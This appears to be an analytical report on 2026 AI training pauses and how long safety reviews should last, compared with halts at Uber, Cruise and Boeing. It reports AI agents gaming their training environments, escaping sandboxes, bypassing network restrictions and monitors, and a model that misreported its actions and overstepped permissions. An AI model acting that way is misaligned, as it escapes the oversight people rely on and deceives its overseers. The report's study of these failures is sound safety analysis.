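The restart became more delicate because part of the cause lay in training itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI found it may have accidentally taught its models some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. Some got high scores for doing so, which reinforces the behaviour. The warning signs had appeared weeks before the attack.

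OpenAI published this finding on 26 August and restarted its largest run two days later. The company had known part of the cause earlier and had announced on 18 August that it was changing how it scores unsafe behaviour, so the restart was less hasty than the dates suggest. But to learn whether the changes worked on a large scale, it had to resume the kind of training that was partly to blame.

By 29 July, OpenAI (2026) had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. It was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI later said that CrowdStrike and other advisers had helped it validate its account of the incident. This work established what had happened in July, but OpenAI has named no outside body that approved its judgement that training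 was safe to resume in August. In its July statement, the company mentioned regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, on the new controls and their effect on research.

### What the monitoring costs

After the summer, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which examine the model's actions in full.

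OpenAI says the monitoring needs 20% more computing, which would stretch 70 days of work to 84, a delay as long as the two-week pause. The real delay is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that OpenAI adds no chips and that running the models limits the speed of the work. Even so, within a few months the lasting safeguards could delay research as much as the pause in which the company installed them.

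Managers under pressure to save money might therefore save more by trimming the monitoring than by ending a pause two days early. A cut from 20% to 15% would also be hard for outsiders to see, whereas a pause is public.

The monitoring came with a rule for stopping work. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A company worried about commercial pressure would want such a rule because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

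### The September pause

A real incident tested that system within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported from OpenAI's account.

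That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since the rule covers the highest level of alert and the passages the press quoted from OpenAI don't give this alert's level. The outcome still shows weaknesses in the summer's repairs, since containment failed and the response was slow, although detection worked.

OpenAI's first report on the incident dates it to 20 September. Its October post, as quoted by The Tribune, says that work resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September as well. NDTV, citing an OpenAI blog post, dated the incident to 2 September, which is almost certainly a misprint.

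Most of the halted work was paused for no more than 11 days, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided some time later to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It permanently abandoned the affected run and the partly trained model, even though it says its scoring had already correctly penalised the behaviour. Discarding the model was expensive, and this is one of the few decisions of the year in which OpenAI plainly gave up something it had paid for.

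The company set two conditions for ending the wider pause. It would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming. Only the first condition required a particular result, since the company could complete the red-teaming whatever it found.

Teams of OpenAI's own agents tried to break out of the research systems. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, which they used to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and blocked the original gap in two independent ways, either of which would have prevented the September incident. It reported finding no route to the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

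The red-teaming also helped people outside the company by uncovering a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a great deal of web software uses. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not issue a new version until after they heard from OpenAI. A developer that weighs only its private costs when deciding how long to search will ignore such benefits.

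OpenAI described the September incident as much less severe than some earlier ones, but important because it was the first since the summer's security work. The incident came 23 days after the largest run restarted. The summer review had included red-teaming but missed this gap. The review may have been too short, or OpenAI may have looked in the wrong places or needed stronger models to attack its defences. In the last two cases, a few more weeks of the same work might not have helped.

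Training resumed with a restriction. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that the responsible course for now is to train frontier models without any live internet access. This may make it harder to train models for tasks on the live web, which would have a commercial cost.

OpenAI resumed training once it believed that it could prevent new incidents, but before it knew the full extent of the old ones. Altman had said in late September that a review of how its agents had used the internet covered petabytes of records and was going more slowly than he would have liked. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The decision to resume will look poor if the old records contain a method that the red-teaming missed.

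### New rules for training, written during a pause

On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out how a developer should justify continuing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI wrote that some structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier RL run continues, but it treated complete safety cases as a goal it had not yet reached.

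The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarised the guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep unalterable records of agents' actions, and repeatedly attack their own defences. They should also have an alarm that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. No such automatic pause was in place on 20 September, so the incident seems to have shaped the advice.

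It is unclear whether OpenAI followed these guidelines when it restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's summary of its October post lists tests, repairs and improvements to monitoring and shutdown systems, but no safety documentation. By mid-November, OpenAI said the new processes it had introduced included safety cases. The guidelines cover only RL training, not when to put a withdrawn product back on sale.

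### What METR and Redwood checked

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

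The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they also looked at OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model of equal or greater ability, and estimated that the monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of their relevant traffic, so even perfect detectors would have missed anything in the rest.

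OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified this when they reported on 22 October. Their pilot assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI extended it and two months before the network gap came to light. The pilot therefore offers no evidence for or against the September repairs that allowed training to resume in October.

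Its timing also limited its use to the public. The two groups published ten weeks after the pilot ended. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest run, released Astra, paused again and resumed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Both groups agreed to these terms for a first attempt and expect more openness next time. Their access was unusually deep, but an arrangement like this can't reassure outsiders about a particular restart.

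### The release that OpenAI dropped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of these halted models that has not returned. OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company.

Astra 6.1 was more dishonest about its own actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more prone to going ahead without permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. These details come from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

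The decision overlapped with the September pause, but OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. The company hopes to train the same base model further with RL and build later GPT-6 models from it. It therefore lost the final stage of training and the sales of one version, but kept the base model, which was the most expensive part.

OpenAI probably gave up only modest revenue by cancelling the model, even though the decision looks like a clear case of safety overriding revenue. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only 25 days, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. Altman told CNBC that dropping the model was part of the normal course of business, because it would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one, so a company that cared only about long-term profit might have cancelled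 it too. OpenAI made the cancellation public, and thezvi praised it for doing so.

Thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had a lead, should hold back its most powerful models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos earlier, in November.

### Whether money set the dates

The evidence that money influenced when these halts ended is circumstantial. No direct evidence has come to light for any of them, such as a launch date that managers fixed before the safety review ended or a test that they dropped because it took too long.

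The events at the end of the summer are the most suggestive of economic pressure. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber ability, and launched the model on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI therefore had good reason to show potential investors that it had resumed work.

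But OpenAI also had a safety argument for the launch. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and restricted its most dangerous abilities. Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reported OpenAI's view that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit release under the company's own rules. Economic pressure and the safety argument both predict the same dates, so we can't use the dates to tell which explanation is right.

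The halts were also similar in length. Fable 5 was off sale for 18 days, OpenAI's summer RL pause lasted two weeks, and its September pause lasted at most 11 days. These halts involved a jailbreak, a break-in by a company's own agents and a gap in a network. If the fault alone determined how long a halt lasted, the lengths would probably vary more. Perhaps two or three weeks is the longest halt a developer or a government will tolerate. With only three cases, the similarity may be a coincidence, and OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended.

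OpenAI, however, discarded a model in training, cancelled a release and accepted a permanent computing cost without being ordered to. Around the end of November, it said that stopping training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for common industry standards at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage, and it gave no figure.

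From July, Anthropic also paused some evaluations and training environments, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Like OpenAI's training pauses, this delayed research but left paying customers' service unchanged. So it provides little evidence of how Anthropic would choose, without a government order, between a long safety review and the revenue from a product on sale.

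Commercial pressure could plausibly have influenced OpenAI's restarts, but there is no proof that it influenced any of them. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them and chose the date, so outsiders could not tell a restart made for good reasons from one made for money. The table leaves out Anthropic's July pause.

| Halt | Who stopped it, and for how long | Conditions for return | Who checked | Unresolved at return | Evidence that money shaped the timing |
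|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, under a US order; 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5, partial return of Mythos 5 from 26 June | A fix for the reported jailbreak that the government would accept | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by Anthropic's account | Variations on the technique; more harmless requests blocked; whether the order was justified | Weak for the date, which the government set; stronger for the terms Anthropic accepted |
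| OpenAI's long-task model | OpenAI; dates not given, back in limited use by early July | New tests, retraining, monitoring of whole sessions, a replay of past failures | OpenAI; no outside check named | Some bad actions still got through, which OpenAI judged minor | None |
| RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI; two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation, red-teaming and wider monitoring | Outsiders checked the account of the incident; none named for the restart | Many other research jobs still paused on 18 August | Circumstantial: planned share sale |
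| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | OpenAI; on hold until 28 August | Smaller runs first, working safeguards, more evidence of good behaviour | No outside approval named | Whether new scoring had removed the behaviour; a network gap that came to light on 20 September | Circumstantial: Astra's launch six days later and the planned share sale |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI; 11 days at most, ending 1 October | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming | OpenAI's own staff and agents | Review of past agent activity; METR and Redwood had not verified repairs to earlier monitoring flaws | None direct; OpenAI abandoned the affected model |
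| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; release cancelled 28 September | No return planned for this version; OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model | OpenAI's internal tests | Whether further training will cure the deception and overstepping | None for haste; a recent flagship made the cancellation cheaper |

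## Halts of many months in robotaxis and aviation

Uber, Cruise and Boeing each kept a product out of service for at least nine months after people died or were seriously injured. Their halts show what happens to a company when a product is out of service for most of a year, which the halts of 2026 were too short to show. Accident investigators and stock-market rules also made more information public about these longer halts than AI developers have published about their own.

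### Uber after the death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The safety driver, who was meant to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone.

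Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. In May, Uber closed its Tempe centre, which had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers. KQED reported that about 300 people lost their jobs.

Uber's cars returned to public roads on 20 December, nine months after they stopped. They drove a one-mile loop near the unit's Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph, down from a previous maximum of 45 mph. Uber had not loosened those limits by November 2019, when the NTSB finished its report. Governments elsewhere made their own decisions. Ontario's transport ministry, for example, said it would make sure it was satisfied with the new precautions before Uber resumed testing in Toronto, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

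Uber lost no fares during the halt, because its self-driving unit had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017. It did lose time, and how much that mattered depended on its rivals' progress, as it does when an AI developer pauses training. Several companies, including General Motors (GM), had pushed back their plans since the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Board Wants to Learn Cause of Fatal Uber Autonomous Car Crash* (2019). But Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, began charging passengers for rides around Phoenix the same month Uber returned to its one-mile loop.

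Uber's engineers seem to have fixed the software well before the restart. In a simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is limited evidence, like OpenAI's replay of its model's old failures, because the engineers knew exactly which case the software had to handle.

Other changes took longer. By December, Uber had put a second person back in each car, turned on the manufacturer's own emergency braking, set up a separate safety department and allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing. Uber had already let the 254 safety drivers in Tempe go, but those who stayed on elsewhere needed at least 30 hours of extra training. The NTSB doesn't report that drivers lost their skills during the halt, and the training taught a stricter way of working. It is therefore better evidence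 that a restart needs preparation than that idle operators lose their skills.

In December 2020, two years after the limited return, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving company. Uber was losing money and the pandemic had reduced its main business, so the halt can explain only part of the decision.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. GM had bought control of the company in 2016 and later raised its stake to about 90% (Michigan Public, 2024). On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the robotaxi misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

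The service continued for another 22 days. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test without a driver and to offer a driverless service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the reasons, including that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date for the suspension.

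The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had intended to play officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody at Cruise told them aloud that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise also gave the media an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. According to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024), the investigation did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive. That finding became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal agency.

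GM's annual report for 2023 attributes the suspension to regulators' perception that Cruise had not been explicit about the car's second movement. But the DMV also judged the vehicles unsafe, so a full and prompt account might not have prevented a halt. It would probably have shortened it, because a regulator can test a repaired car more easily than it can regain trust in a company.

Much of the halt was voluntary. The suspension allowed Cruise to keep testing with safety drivers, but the company stopped that too, along with all manual driving. It resumed manual driving in Phoenix in April 2024 and testing with safety drivers there the following month, but it never resumed its driverless service.

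### Why GM closed Cruise

Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, parted with several key executives and laid off nearly a quarter of its workers, according to Smart Cities Dive. In January 2024, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that the underlying technology was sound and that GM remained committed to it. On 10 December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the accident.

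The revenue Cruise lost during the halt was tiny by GM's standards. Cruise had revenue of $102 million in each of 2022 and 2023. At that rate, it lost at most $115 million over the 413 days from the suspension to GM's announcement. Its fines over the accident came to only $2.1 million, according to GM's annual report for 2024.

Restructuring charges were much larger, at about $1.6 billion. Cruise recorded $0.5 billion at the end of 2023, $0.6 billion in June 2024, when it shelved a purpose-built robotaxi called the Origin, and $0.5 billion when GM ended the robotaxi programme. The last charge is a cost of closing Cruise, and GM doesn't say how much of the Origin charge resulted from the halt.

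The halt may have saved GM money in the short run. Cruise's reported operating costs fell from $3.09 billion in 2023 to $2.57 billion in 2024. If those figures include all the restructuring charges, its costs excluding those charges fell by about $1.1 billion. A company that loses money on its service can reduce its losses by suspending it, as long as it still has time to build a profitable one.

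Cruise's finances were weak before the accident. Its costs in 2022 were about 25 times its revenue, and GM spent an estimated $10 billion on it in total, according to IoT World Today. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 without a comparable accident. GM might therefore have lost patience even if Cruise had never halted.

The competition that GM cited was partly a result of the halt. Cruise and Waymo had both been testing in San Francisco (photograph caption in Audacy, *Driverless taxi test shut down in Calif*, 2023), and Waymo expanded while Cruise was off the road. GM's finance chief said the company had also approached potential investors over the previous year (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*). Cruise would have been hard to sell to them without permits to run its main service.

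Cruise's losses made it dependent on GM, and its poor disclosure probably prolonged a halt during which its main rival moved ahead. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed to the closure, but a halt of the same length would have been much less likely to close a business like Boeing's, which was profitable and had customers with few alternatives.

### What the 737 MAX grounding cost

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a flight-control system had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Regulators around the world grounded the model that month. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared it to fly again 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. AVweb's *Boeing Suffers Record Losses In 2020* noted that Europe's regulator did the same on 27 January 2021, the day Boeing published its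 annual results.

Boeing's 2019 accounts show the cost of the halt most clearly, because the pandemic had not yet affected air travel. Boeing delivered 380 airliners that year, down from 806 in 2018 (Boeing, 2020). Its operations generated $15.3 billion in cash in 2018 but used $2.4 billion in 2019. Its debt almost doubled, from $13.8 billion to $27.3 billion.

Airlines pay most of the price of an aircraft on delivery, and Boeing kept building MAXs it could not deliver. It suspended production only in January 2020, according to Fortune (2020). AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, counted 450 aircraft still in storage after the grounding and wrote that most analysts expected Boeing to need until the end of 2022 to deliver them. The grounding therefore delayed much of Boeing's cash rather than eliminating it. An AI developer can't defer its sales this way, because it can't store the answers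 its idle chips would have produced.

In the last quarter of 2019 alone, Boeing added $9.2 billion to its estimates of what the grounding would cost:

- $2.6 billion for compensation and other concessions to airlines.

- $2.6 billion for higher production costs, mostly because it now expected to build and deliver the aircraft more slowly.

- About $4 billion for the production stop and the slow restart that would follow.

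A long halt keeps costing money after it ends, as the last item shows. Boeing's factory resumed work in May 2020 at a low rate because workers and suppliers could not return to full speed at once. A year after the stop began, Boeing (2021) still recorded $468 million in abnormal production costs in a single quarter.

Some of Boeing's payments resulted from the crashes themselves, and Boeing would have owed them however long the grounding lasted. The clearest example is a $744 million charge to settle a criminal fraud case over the aircraft's certification, which included $500 million for the victims' families, according to The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020*. The $11.9 billion loss also includes a $6.5 billion charge on a different aircraft, the 777X, and the effects of the pandemic, so it does not measure the cost of the grounding alone.

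Boeing lost customers more slowly than it lost cash. At the end of 2019, it still had orders for more than 5,400 commercial aircraft, worth $377 billion. A year later it had just over 4,000, worth $282 billion, according to SC Biz News, a business news site in South Carolina. Airlines can usually cancel without penalty once a delivery is a year late, and the pandemic gave many of them a reason to do so.

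Other airlines kept buying the MAX. Boeing took orders for 30 at the Dubai Air Show during the grounding, and its *2024 annual report* describes the aircraft as sold out to the end of the decade. Only Airbus sold a comparable jet in large numbers, and its buyers already had to wait years. An airline that left Boeing's queue would have joined the back of Airbus's, whereas many AI customers can move to a rival within days.

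### Getting pilots and aircraft ready

After the FAA approved the MAX's return to service, airlines still had to install new software, train their pilots and prepare aircraft that had stood idle for up to 20 months. US passenger flights resumed on 29 December 2020, six weeks after the approval.

Boeing had long argued that pilots needed only a computer course to fly the MAX. In January 2020, it instead recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and the FAA later required it. In a hypothetical example, an airline has 1,000 MAX pilots and one simulator, which trains two pilots at a time in two-hour sessions for 20 hours a day. Training everyone would take 50 days, so the airline would have to bring its aircraft back in stages or rent more simulators. As at Uber, the training mainly taught people new procedures. Many MAX pilots had kept flying older 737s, so their retraining is weak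 evidence of how quickly pilots lose their skills.

Mechanics also have to look after a parked aircraft by running its engines, maintaining its batteries, protecting it against corrosion and keeping insects and dirt out of its sensors. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its airline had to test the type of sensor involved in the crashes and fly the plane without passengers. An AI model taken offline needs far less of this work, although customers still have to retest their own systems when it is restored.

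### The return dates that Boeing missed

In July 2019, Boeing based its financial estimates on approval early in the fourth quarter. In November, it said that deliveries could resume in December and passenger flights in January, but neither did.

On 12 December 2019, FAA administrator Steve Dickson met Boeing chief executive Dennis Muilenburg. The agency told Congress that it was concerned about Boeing's unrealistic schedule and about the perception that the company's public statements were meant to force the FAA to act faster. Within two weeks, Boeing announced the production stop and replaced Muilenburg. In January, it moved its estimate to mid-2020, which also proved too early.

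The rebuke is much more direct evidence of commercial pressure on a safety review than anything known about the AI halts of 2026. It doesn't show that the pressure worked, since the FAA took another 11 months to clear the MAX. In that time it made Boeing separate some wiring bundles that could in theory short-circuit and move the aircraft's tail controls. If the FAA had kept to Boeing's schedule, the MAX would have returned before that repair. Boeing thought the change unnecessary because older 737s had flown safely with similar wiring for decades, so people can reasonably disagree about how much the extra time improved safety.

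The optimistic dates probably hurt Boeing too. It kept building aircraft for most of 2019 because it expected an early return, then had to pay to store them. Airlines repeatedly put the MAX into their timetables and took it out again. But an honest forecast of 20 months might have led suppliers to close production lines and customers to cancel sooner. A developer that has halted an AI model faces the same choice between an optimistic and an honest estimate when it tells customers how long to wait.

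### The order in which losses arrive

Of the three companies, Boeing comes closest to a simple sequence. It lost cash within weeks, and customers began to cancel in large numbers once deliveries were a year late. By then it had stopped making the MAX. Boeing moved its own workers to other jobs at first, but Spirit AeroSystems, which makes its fuselage, announced about 2,800 layoffs within weeks of the production stop. Boeing never gave up the MAX, because airlines still wanted thousands of the planes.

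| Halt | Cash | Customers | Staff and operating skill | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit: nine months to a limited return | No fares to lose | None at the time | About 300 jobs gone after two months; 30 hours of extra training for returning drivers | Agreed to sell after 33 months |
| Cruise: 13 months without a driverless service | At most $115 million in revenue; underlying costs fell | Service closed to riders at once; Waymo still running | Nearly a quarter of staff laid off within three months; key executives left | Ended funding after 13 months |
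| Boeing 737 MAX: 20 months in the US | $2.4 billion used up by operations in 2019 | Large fall in orders in 2020, partly because of the pandemic | Factory stopped after ten months; pilots needed simulator training | Kept the aircraft |

At Uber and Cruise, people left much earlier in the sequence. Neither unit earned much, and wages were a large cost that its owner could cut quickly. These departures made a full return harder. A company that dismisses its operators must hire and train new ones, and if it also loses engineers, fewer people will understand the system it is trying to repair during the safety review.

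The 2026 halts ended before anything similar could happen at an AI developer. During its 18-day halt, Anthropic lost some sales and perhaps a few customers, but it had no reason to lay off staff. In a much longer halt, a developer might lose its engineers even without layoffs, because rivals would be eager to hire them. A developer that depends on investors and has little revenue would be more exposed than Anthropic, since its backers could decide, as GM did, that the business would take too long to make money.

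### Halt length and product life

Fable 5's 18-day suspension took up about 10% of a six-month selling window, while the 20-month grounding of Boeing's MAX took up about 7% of an aircraft's 25-year life. By this measure, the AI halt was longer, equivalent to grounding the MAX for 30 months.

The comparison helps explain why a few weeks can feel very long to an AI developer, but it is a poor guide to the money at stake. An airframe wears out largely through take-offs and landings, so a parked aircraft keeps much of its useful life and its airline can retire it later. An AI model loses value over time whether or not anyone uses it. The 25-year life is also relevant to the airline's losses, whereas Boeing's depended on late deliveries, compensation and cancelled orders.

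The loss also depends on when in the selling window the halt falls. If a model earns the most just after its release, when it is ahead of its rivals, an 18-day halt at the start may cost far more than 10% of its revenue. The same halt in the sixth month may cost very little, because many customers are about to move to a successor.

A product's short life doesn't make its faults quicker to find and repair. Uber took nine months to return to a one-mile loop, which is one and a half times as long as an AI model is typically sold. A developer facing a safety review of that length would probably retire the model and put the repair into its successor, as OpenAI hopes to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers and investors would then press for the new model's release instead of the old one's return.

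## How long a safety review should last

A safety review has no natural end, because engineers can always run another test. Whoever has the authority to resume deployment must decide when another day of work is no longer worth the delay. To do that, they need to know how much the tests have shown and how quickly the work is still reducing the risk.

### Steps that take time

A safety review starts by finding the cause of the incident. Engineers can divide the logs among many people and machines, but experiments are slower because engineers need the result of each one to choose the next. The first plausible cause may not be the only one. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, closing the network route would not have changed the training rewards that may have encouraged agents to look for such a route.

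Some repairs take much longer than others. An engineer can block a network address in minutes, but training a classifier or retraining a model can take days or weeks. Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

Tests on separate requests can run in parallel, so ten times as many chips finish them in about a tenth of the time. But adding chips doesn't shorten a task that takes an agent three days. If a test fails, the developer has to revise the repair, and the tests already passed were run on the old version of the system.

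Outside reviewers need access and time to learn how the system works. They can learn while the developer is still making repairs, but they can't finish the review until there is a final version to examine.

In a hypothetical review, finding the cause takes four days, the repair three, the tests three and the outside check two, for a total of 12 days. If the model fails at the end of testing, repeating the repair and the tests adds another six. A manager in a hurry will find the last two steps the easiest to shorten, because the developer can call the testing sufficient at any time but can't easily restore a model without showing that it made some repair.

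### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose the developer runs n independent tests of the repaired system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n (Cook, 2010, *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*), so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero.

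To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 clean runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that takes 30 days.

Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs. The developer could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 474,000 runs for the same 95% confidence. If it decides this after seeing the failure, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

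The rule can also overstate the risk. A developer that adds up the upper limits for ten separate faults will usually get too high a total, because this assumes a near-worst case for all ten at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism and proposes a different formula for combining and comparing risks.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on how much the model is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends calculating the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate times the number of requests, when judging a model before release. A model that receives 50 million requests a day of the kind tested could pass and still fail up to 500 times a day. That might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for working cyberattacks.

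### Why clean tests may prove less than they seem

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and they rarely are. Developers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so one template's results tend to go the same way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, applies a standard correction:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

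Here m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300,000 runs provide as much information as about 158,000 independent runs. To match 300,000 independent runs, the developer would need 570,000 runs, which would take 57 days. With 25 tests per template and the same correlation, it would need 102 days. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, but the direction of the error is certain.

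A longer safety review can still miss failures if it only repeats the same prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failure in three attempts, and that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures. A developer whose tests leave out those prompts can get clean results for weeks.

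The tests may also differ from what users and attackers do. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most of the real questions were ordinary, though, so the comparison doesn't show how close the tests are to real attacks. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so even perfectly representative prompts could give too favourable a result.

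How long a safety review of an agent should last depends a lot on whether the agent can save its progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results provide that confidence for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, they provide it for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in real use than it was in the tests.

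An agent that works for days and can leave files for itself is closer to one that saves its progress than to one that starts over on each attempt. A developer that resets the agent after every test could therefore greatly underestimate what it might achieve over a long session.

### Getting more from each test

Better tests can shorten a review without lowering its standard. Kaur recommends first trying a set of tests on a model known to have the fault. After an incident, the developer already has such a model in the version it halted. If the tests rarely catch the fault in that version, a clean result on the repaired one is weak evidence that the repair worked.

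Suppose a team of attackers would break the halted version nine times in ten and a properly repaired version one time in ten. If the team fails to break the new version, the odds that the fault is still there fall by a factor of nine. If a second, independent team also fails, the odds fall by a factor of 81 in total. By Kaur's measure, the two failed attacks together provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

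A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of attempts, because the attacking team learns from each attempt and adapts the next. Teams also have to look for new methods, because repeating the attack that caused the incident shows little beyond whether the developer has blocked it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate the risk of dangerous answers that have not appeared in testing. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The method estimates that chance for each prompt, measures how it rises among the riskiest prompts, and extends the pattern to a much larger number of prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

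The forecasting method can replace weeks of testing with a calculation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a restart decision. The method underestimated the risk of the single riskiest prompt in 34% of forecasts. It also assumes that test prompts come from the same mixture as real ones, the assumption attackers are most likely to break.

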